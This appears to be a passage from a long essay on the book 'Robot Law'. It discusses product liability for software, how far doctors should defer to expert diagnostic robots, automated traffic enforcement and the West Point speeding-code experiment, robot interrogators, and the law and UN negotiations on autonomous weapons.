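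The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. They must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

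These rules deal with much of Karnow's problem, but not all of it. Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption is much narrower than Cooper's immunity, since a company that builds the software into a robot and sells it remains liable. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in negligence-type claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which left those claims to national law.

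### Millar and Kerr's expert robots

Most of these arguments concern robots that do something wrong, but Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, ask what should happen when a robot is usually better than people. Their main example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 before IBM adapted it for medicine.

Millar and Kerr describe Watson as unpredictable by design. It searches a huge and changing body of information and learns which connections produce good answers, so its programmers can't predict its answers even if they read every line of its code. A factory robot that paints cars, by contrast, should never surprise its programmers.

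Millar and Kerr compare Watson's abilities to human expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists often could not reproduce an experiment from the published instructions and had to work alongside someone who had done it. Experts have "tacit knowledge", which they can use but cannot fully put into rules. Millar and Kerr see a weak form of it in Watson, whose abilities also go beyond what its written rules explain, but they do not claim that Watson understands anything or has desires.

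They define a robot as an expert when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. Success at one task doesn't establish expertise at another, so winning *Jeopardy!* did not make Watson an expert on cancer. A driverless car would qualify if its safety record beat the average human driver's by a margin that experts had set in advance. One of their examples was Google's driverless car, whose successor, Waymo, publishes its own comparisons of injury crashes involving its cars and human drivers. To meet the definition, such a comparison would have to cover similar roads and conditions, and experts would have to agree on the margin. Confirmation from outside the company would strengthen the evidence.

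Millar and Kerr use this account to reject Richards and Smart's view of robots as tools, which they say would make Watson "a really smart toaster". They think the metaphor obscures what Watson does and steers courts towards product liability, which suits machines that break, whereas an expert robot may give a harmful answer without any defect or malfunction in the usual sense. Millar and Kerr are right that "tool" describes Watson's performance poorly. But Richards and Smart are mainly concerned with who is responsible for a machine's actions, and a hospital can be responsible for using a system it owns even if that system outperforms its doctors.

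### When the robot and the doctor disagree

Under evidence-based medicine, doctors should choose the treatment best supported by the available evidence. Millar and Kerr apply the same principle to the choice of who decides. If the evidence shows that a robot diagnoses better than doctors do, that is a reason to let the robot make the diagnoses. They call this the "normative pull of evidence".

The principle matters most when a doctor and a robot disagree and there is no time to work out why. A doctor who overrules the robot and turns out to be wrong will struggle to justify the decision. If the doctor turns out to be right, Millar and Kerr put that down to moral luck, because nobody could have known beforehand that this was the time to overrule the robot. They accept that robots will sometimes make obvious mistakes, as Watson did when it placed Toronto in the United States, but they expect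 such mistakes to be hard to spot in an emergency.

A hypothetical example, made up for this report, shows how strong the argument is. A robot and a doctor each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The robot is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. The robot alone is right for 95 patients (0.95 × 0.10 × 1,000), and the doctor alone is right for 45 (0.05 × 0.90 × 1,000). They therefore disagree on 140 patients, or 14%, and the robot is right in 95 of those cases, or about 68%.

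The robot's and the expert's errors may not be independent, because a blurred scan could mislead both. Suppose both are wrong about 40 patients instead of the 5 expected from independent errors. They then disagree about only 70 patients, and the robot is right about 60 of them, or 86%. Their agreement also becomes less reassuring, since about 4% of their shared answers are wrong instead of about 0.6%. If they are never wrong together, the robot is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, the lowest share possible at these accuracy rates.

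A rule that the doctor always wins would therefore reduce accuracy from 95% to 90%. But a doctor who could tell when the robot was likely to be wrong would raise accuracy above 95%. If their errors were independent, and the doctor overruled the robot 40 times and was right 30 times, the pair would get 970 of 1,000 patients right. Millar and Kerr say that an occasional successful override gives no systematic basis for choosing when to overrule the robot. A hospital could look for such a basis by recording overrides and checking the results. If doctors reliably did better with a certain kind of patient, the normative pull of evidence would favour the doctor in those cases.

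Millar and Kerr also identify a paradox about responsibility. When a doctor's diagnosis harms a patient, other doctors can testify about whether the reasoning was sound, but perhaps nobody can explain a robot's reasoning, and the hospital can point only to the robot's record. The evidence that justified trusting the robot in general does little to explain what went wrong in a particular case. Millar and Kerr hesitate to require robots to explain their reasoning, since that could exclude some robots that would do more good. One of the two has deep sympathy for human intuition, but they concede that this does not help a court assess liability.

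### Malpractice law and moral crumple zones

Kerr returned to the problem with Froomkin and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them, because a doctor who ignores a better method falls below the standard of care. A doctor and a machine may do best together at first, because they make different mistakes. But as machines improve, fear of lawsuits could push hospitals to leave diagnosis entirely to the machines. New medical data would then come increasingly from the machines' own decisions, which doctors might be unable to check. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau would change the standard of care to require that doctors participate meaningfully.

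This is an important qualification to Millar and Kerr's chapter, because a decision that is best for each patient today could make diagnosis worse in the long run. But keeping a doctor involved leads to worse decisions if the doctor mostly overrules correct answers, and a doctor who approves every answer the machine gives adds no protection.

Such a doctor may also be blamed. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible when an automated system they had little control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator.

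Courts have long looked to the human operator when an automated machine causes harm. Hubbard's 2014 article cites a 1949 case in which a federal court found the operator of a plane "under robot control" negligent for failing to keep a proper lookout. That ruling is reasonable if the operator could have seen and avoided the other aircraft, but it would be harder to defend if the automation had left too little time to react.

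The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car occurred in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which was testing the car, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been watching her phone, so she was partly to blame, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

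## Should machines enforce the law, question suspects or choose targets in war?

The last two parts of *Robot Law* deal with machines that governments use to fine, question or kill people. Patients usually want the most accurate diagnosis available, whether it comes from a person or a machine, but the contributors to these parts doubt that accuracy is enough to justify such government uses.

### From camera to fine

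Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti wrote both of the book's chapters on automated law enforcement, and Dominic Larkin joined them on one. Hartzog is a law professor and the others taught at West Point, the US Army's academy. They define automated law enforcement as the use of machines to detect violations, decide on them or impose penalties with little or no human judgment.

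*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article that draws on both chapters, divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light system can automate all three: a camera photographs the car, software looks up the owner from the number plate, and a printer produces a ticket to be posted. Automating one step also creates pressure to automate the next. If cameras detect far more violations than officers can review, the police must either ignore most of them or automate the review as well.

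Many laws rest on the assumption that the police will catch only some offenders and excuse some of those they catch. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have a defence of necessity. An officer or judge can recognise that situation when it arises, but a programmer has to anticipate it. Sensors can also mislead. A robotic car sliding through a stop sign on snow might record that it had stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning.

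Hartzog and colleagues also object that perfect enforcement could make some political protest impossible, because people sometimes have to break a law to show that it is unjust, as Martin Luther King and Gandhi did. Calo gave an everyday example of imperfect enforcement in Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees*. Jaywalking was illegal in both Seattle and New York, but New Yorkers were much less likely to get a ticket.

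New York's council voted to legalise jaywalking in 2024, so lax enforcement may have given the city time to see that the rule was bad. But strict enforcement might have brought the change sooner by annoying everyone. Discretion had also been unfair. Supporters of the change said more than 90% of the previous year's tickets had gone to Black and Latino people. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argued that automated traffic enforcement could end stops that police use as a pretext to look for other crimes.

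Their early safeguards were protection against "automation bias" (the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily), a right of appeal and limits on surveillance. The 2015 article proposes more generally that a government that automates one step should preserve human judgment and inefficiency at another. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked about 40 possible red-light violations a day and rejected around 20% of them. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot.

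Modesto is a good model because the officer's time went into catching mistakes. Inefficiency that burdens the accused has no such value. A city could automate its fines and keep a slow, confusing appeals process run by humans, which would preserve inefficiency but make the system worse. At We Robot in 2013, the legal scholar Harry Surden suggested a better rule based on automated copyright claims on YouTube. He thought appealing a claim should be as easy as having a video removed.

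An appeal also requires access to the evidence. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the authors wanted a standards body for automated enforcement and code that outsiders could examine. American courts, for example, have found serious flaws in breathalyzers and their software, but according to Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, defendants still struggle to obtain the source code.

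### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Speeding seems ideal for automated enforcement because guilt appears to depend on comparing two numbers. Shay and her co-authors tested this for their chapter *Do robots dream of electric laws?* They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and compiled a realistic set of speed limits for the route. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who were third-year computer science students at West Point according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each had two weeks to write, without collaborating, a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

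The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, which left room to tolerate minor violations. They gave the third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing.

According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets on this one-hour trip, on a route that had at most two police cars and often none. The specification reduced but did not eliminate the variation.

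For example, suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a 55 mph limit. The car travels at 57 mph for 40 seconds, slows to 54 mph for 5 seconds, then travels at 58 mph for 60 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 100 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but ignoring dips of less than ten seconds | 1 |
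| Tickets only for speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the first rule would produce 1,000 tickets for the same driving, but the other totals would not change.

In the recorded data, the Prius exceeded the speed limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would punish drivers who were trying to comply. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written, all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

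The full range of results makes the law look more ambiguous than it is. Students told to follow the letter of the law should issue more tickets than students told to follow its intent, so some of the variation came from the instructions. Differences within each group are better evidence of ambiguity. The students had no legal training, and a traffic lawyer would probably have rejected the idea of issuing one ticket per reading. The researchers also didn't give the same data to police officers, who might have disagreed with one another just as much.

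The experiment shows that someone has to choose the rules that the statute leaves open, and that a contractor could do so without any legislator noticing. The authors' advice against leaving such decisions to outside programmers follows directly from this result. The experiment does not show that automated speeding tickets must be arbitrary, because a police force would use one tested program, not 52.

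### Does adding a lawyer help?

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether programmers turn law into code more accurately when they work with someone trained in law. They asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of recordings so they could see how mistakes arose as well as what the finished tools did.

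Even the teams with a legal expert mostly built tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it was. The participants did not notice the errors. Their different training contributed to the problem, because the computer scientists and law students read the statute differently and had no method for reconciling their readings. The teams were small and made up of students, so the study cannot show how experienced professionals would perform, but it suggests that including a legal expert does not by itself prevent such errors.

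Agreeing on meanings before encoding a law may help more. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different results unless they had first agreed on key terms. This supports both the use of a written specification and Bryant Walker Smith's call in *Robot Law* for shared definitions. But coders who agree can all be wrong, so the 2026 paper proposes checking encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes.

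Lawyers can also miss errors in code written for them to read. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for statutes and reports a test with French lawyers. After a two-hour introduction, they reviewed a program that implemented part of the US tax code and contained a deliberate bug. Seven said they could certify that the program matched the law exactly, but only two of the seven spotted the bug. The researchers found this very encouraging after so little training. It would be alarming for a government that wanted lawyers to approve its enforcement software, although these lawyers were working with unfamiliar foreign law.

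*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations and concludes that some of their mathematical problems could have gone unnoticed even if the drafters had written the regulations as code.

A more promising approach is to run the competing interpretations before choosing one. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) does this for Italy's electoral law, applying every reading the text allows to data from the 2022 general election. A legislature could do the same with speeding laws. If it saw that four plausible programs would issue 100, 2, 1 and 0 tickets for the same short drive, it could choose the result it wanted and write that into the law.

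### Robot interrogators

*Robot Law* discusses privacy mostly in its law enforcement chapters and has no separate part on it. Thomasen's chapter is about robots that question suspects. Such a robot could detect bodily signals that a human interviewer would miss, while its social design encouraged the suspect to trust it. Thomasen argues that this combination strains privacy and the right to silence.

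The technology was already in development when she wrote. Researchers at the University of Arizona had built AVATAR, a kiosk in which an animated officer asks travellers questions while sensors monitor their voice, eyes and movements for signs of deception. US border officials tried it at Nogales, Arizona, in 2012.

A suspect can normally protect the right to silence by refusing to speak. That does not work against a machine that measures pulse or eye movements, because the suspect cannot stop them at will. Even the suspect's reaction to an unanswered question might give the police information.

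Thomasen works in Canada, where section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches. A court there would have to decide whether reading someone's body from across a table counts as a search. Section 7 protects the right to silence. In *R. v. Hebert* (1990), a suspect had refused to talk to the police, who then put an undercover officer in his cell. The Supreme Court of Canada held that such an officer may listen but may not actively draw out a confession.

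A robot interrogator differs from that officer because the suspect knows it is working for the police. Human detectives are also allowed to be friendly, so the robot's ability to win trust is not enough to make it unlawful. The sensors are the more serious problem, especially if the suspect does not know what they measure.

Excluding the robot's conclusions from trials would not solve this. Canadian courts do not accept polygraph results as evidence of a witness's truthfulness, but in *R. v. Oickle* (2000) the Supreme Court upheld the use of confessions that followed a failed polygraph test. Police could likewise use a robot's reading to press a suspect for a confession, then rely on the confession alone. A useful safeguard would have to apply during questioning, for example letting the suspect refuse the sensors and speak to a human.

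### Can a new weapon change what is necessary?

The chapters on war concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, restricts their use as it does the use of any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. Military necessity allows them to use the force they need to achieve a legitimate military aim, unless another rule forbids it. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

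In *Asleep at the switch?* (2019), a summary of their chapter, Kerr and Szilagyi dispute the common belief that armies will inevitably adopt autonomous weapons. They also argue that applying existing law to such weapons is riskier than it appears. They start from the law's "technological neutrality", meaning that the same general principles apply whatever the weapon. Those principles depend on circumstances, and what a commander regards as necessary depends partly on what the army can do. A disruptive weapon makes new operations possible, and commanders may come to see some of them as necessary. The weapon could therefore expand the violence that the law appears to permit, without any change in the law. Kerr and Szilagyi call this a "force multiplier of military necessity".

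Suppose an enemy unit will be in a crowded district for ten minutes. If no soldiers can reach it in time, the commander doesn't have to decide whether to attack. A swarm of autonomous drones nearby would make an attack possible, and letting the unit escape would begin to look like a failure.

The history of submarines gives the argument some support. A 1936 protocol required submarine crews to put everyone on a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it. Submarines had little room for survivors and were vulnerable on the surface, and during the Second World War both sides sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the law of submarine warfare but, citing British and American conduct, did not base his sentence on those violations. The rule survived, but submarines had weakened its enforcement.

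Kerr and Szilagyi argue more convincingly about commanders' perceptions than about the law itself. In the crowded district, the drones would make an attack possible without making civilian deaths more acceptable. Better technology can also tighten legal limits. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, so an army with a more precise weapon may be unable to justify using a cruder one. Whether autonomous weapons loosen or tighten the limits in practice will depend on how armies use them, and neutral principles do not guarantee that the limits will tighten.

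### The Martens Clause

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants to prohibit machines from choosing targets in war. His chapter relies on the Martens Clause, which a Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the modern version, people in situations that no treaty covers still have the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

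No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, but Asaro does not think this makes them acceptable. He argues that the Martens Clause, together with an emerging custom, supports a ban on weapons that lack "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 popularised that phrase in 2013. It roughly means that a person must have enough information, time and authority to make a real judgment about an attack. Someone who merely presses a button whenever a computer recommends it would not have this control.

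Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can support a ban on autonomous weapons. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies to matters treaties don't cover. On a broader reading, a weapon can be unlawful solely because it violates humanity and public conscience. The International Court of Justice cited the Clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that their use would be illegal in every circumstance. If the Clause did not produce a complete ban on nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to produce one on autonomous weapons without further agreement.

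Asaro's appeal to custom has a similar problem. Customary law normally requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. Many states support human control, but several military powers are developing weapons that can operate without it. His argument is more persuasive as a reason to write a new treaty. States did this in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before the weapons became common in war.

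### Would machines follow the law better than soldiers?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Decades of psychological research show that real people do none of this reliably, particularly in combat. Heller thinks progress in sensors and AI will eventually enable autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

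Better compliance would create the same pressure to delegate that Kerr himself, writing with Millar, described for medical robots. But Heller's claim is a prediction, and a weapon's record in one setting would be little guide to its performance in another. Phalanx, which has long defended ships against incoming missiles, does not have to tell a fighter from a frightened civilian in a city. Evidence from current wars is also limited. Heller notes that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack autonomously, but it is unclear whether either side has used them without human supervision.

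Heller also rejects the objection that only a being with moral judgment should decide to kill. In his view, autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so the moral decision belongs to those people.

This is a good answer to anyone who imagines the weapon as a wicked soldier, but it does not settle whether the people who wrote the rules made an adequate decision about a particular attack. In the speeding experiment, 52 programmers disagreed about how to count violations of a numerical limit. Rules about who counts as a combatant are much harder to write, and a commander who activates the weapon may not know which interpretation its programmers chose.

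Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people use their judgment to approve the weapon instead of supervising its attacks. Certification could catch bad targeting rules before anyone is hurt, and it makes sense where a human supervisor would be too slow to help. But its value depends on how closely the tests resemble the battlefield, and the work with lawyers on Catala suggests that experts can easily approve faulty code.

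The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that if autonomous weapons reduce casualties, democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. This objection applies even if the machines obey the law. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so this is an objection to modern warfare in general. That reply shows that the problem is old, but does not make it smaller. Hartzog and colleagues have a similar worry about policing, because governments are likely to use force or punishment more often when it is easier to do so.

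### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The conference makes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

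Support for new rules is broader in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote but cannot bind states to a ban. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging progress on the subject. The United States and Russia voted against it.

The experts' 2025 draft used ideas close to Asaro's, but in looser language. It referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the amount of control required can vary with the weapon and the situation. This wording could allow a ship's missile defence to react by itself while requiring closer supervision of attacks in a city. It also lets states disagree about what is appropriate. The Martens Clause was part of the framework from the beginning, since the convention's preamble repeats it.

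The draft's special rules for autonomous weapons also fit Kerr and Szilagyi's view that general principles are not enough. These similarities don't show that *Robot Law* influenced the negotiators, since Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were pressing governments for human control before the book appeared. Asaro was also active in that movement.
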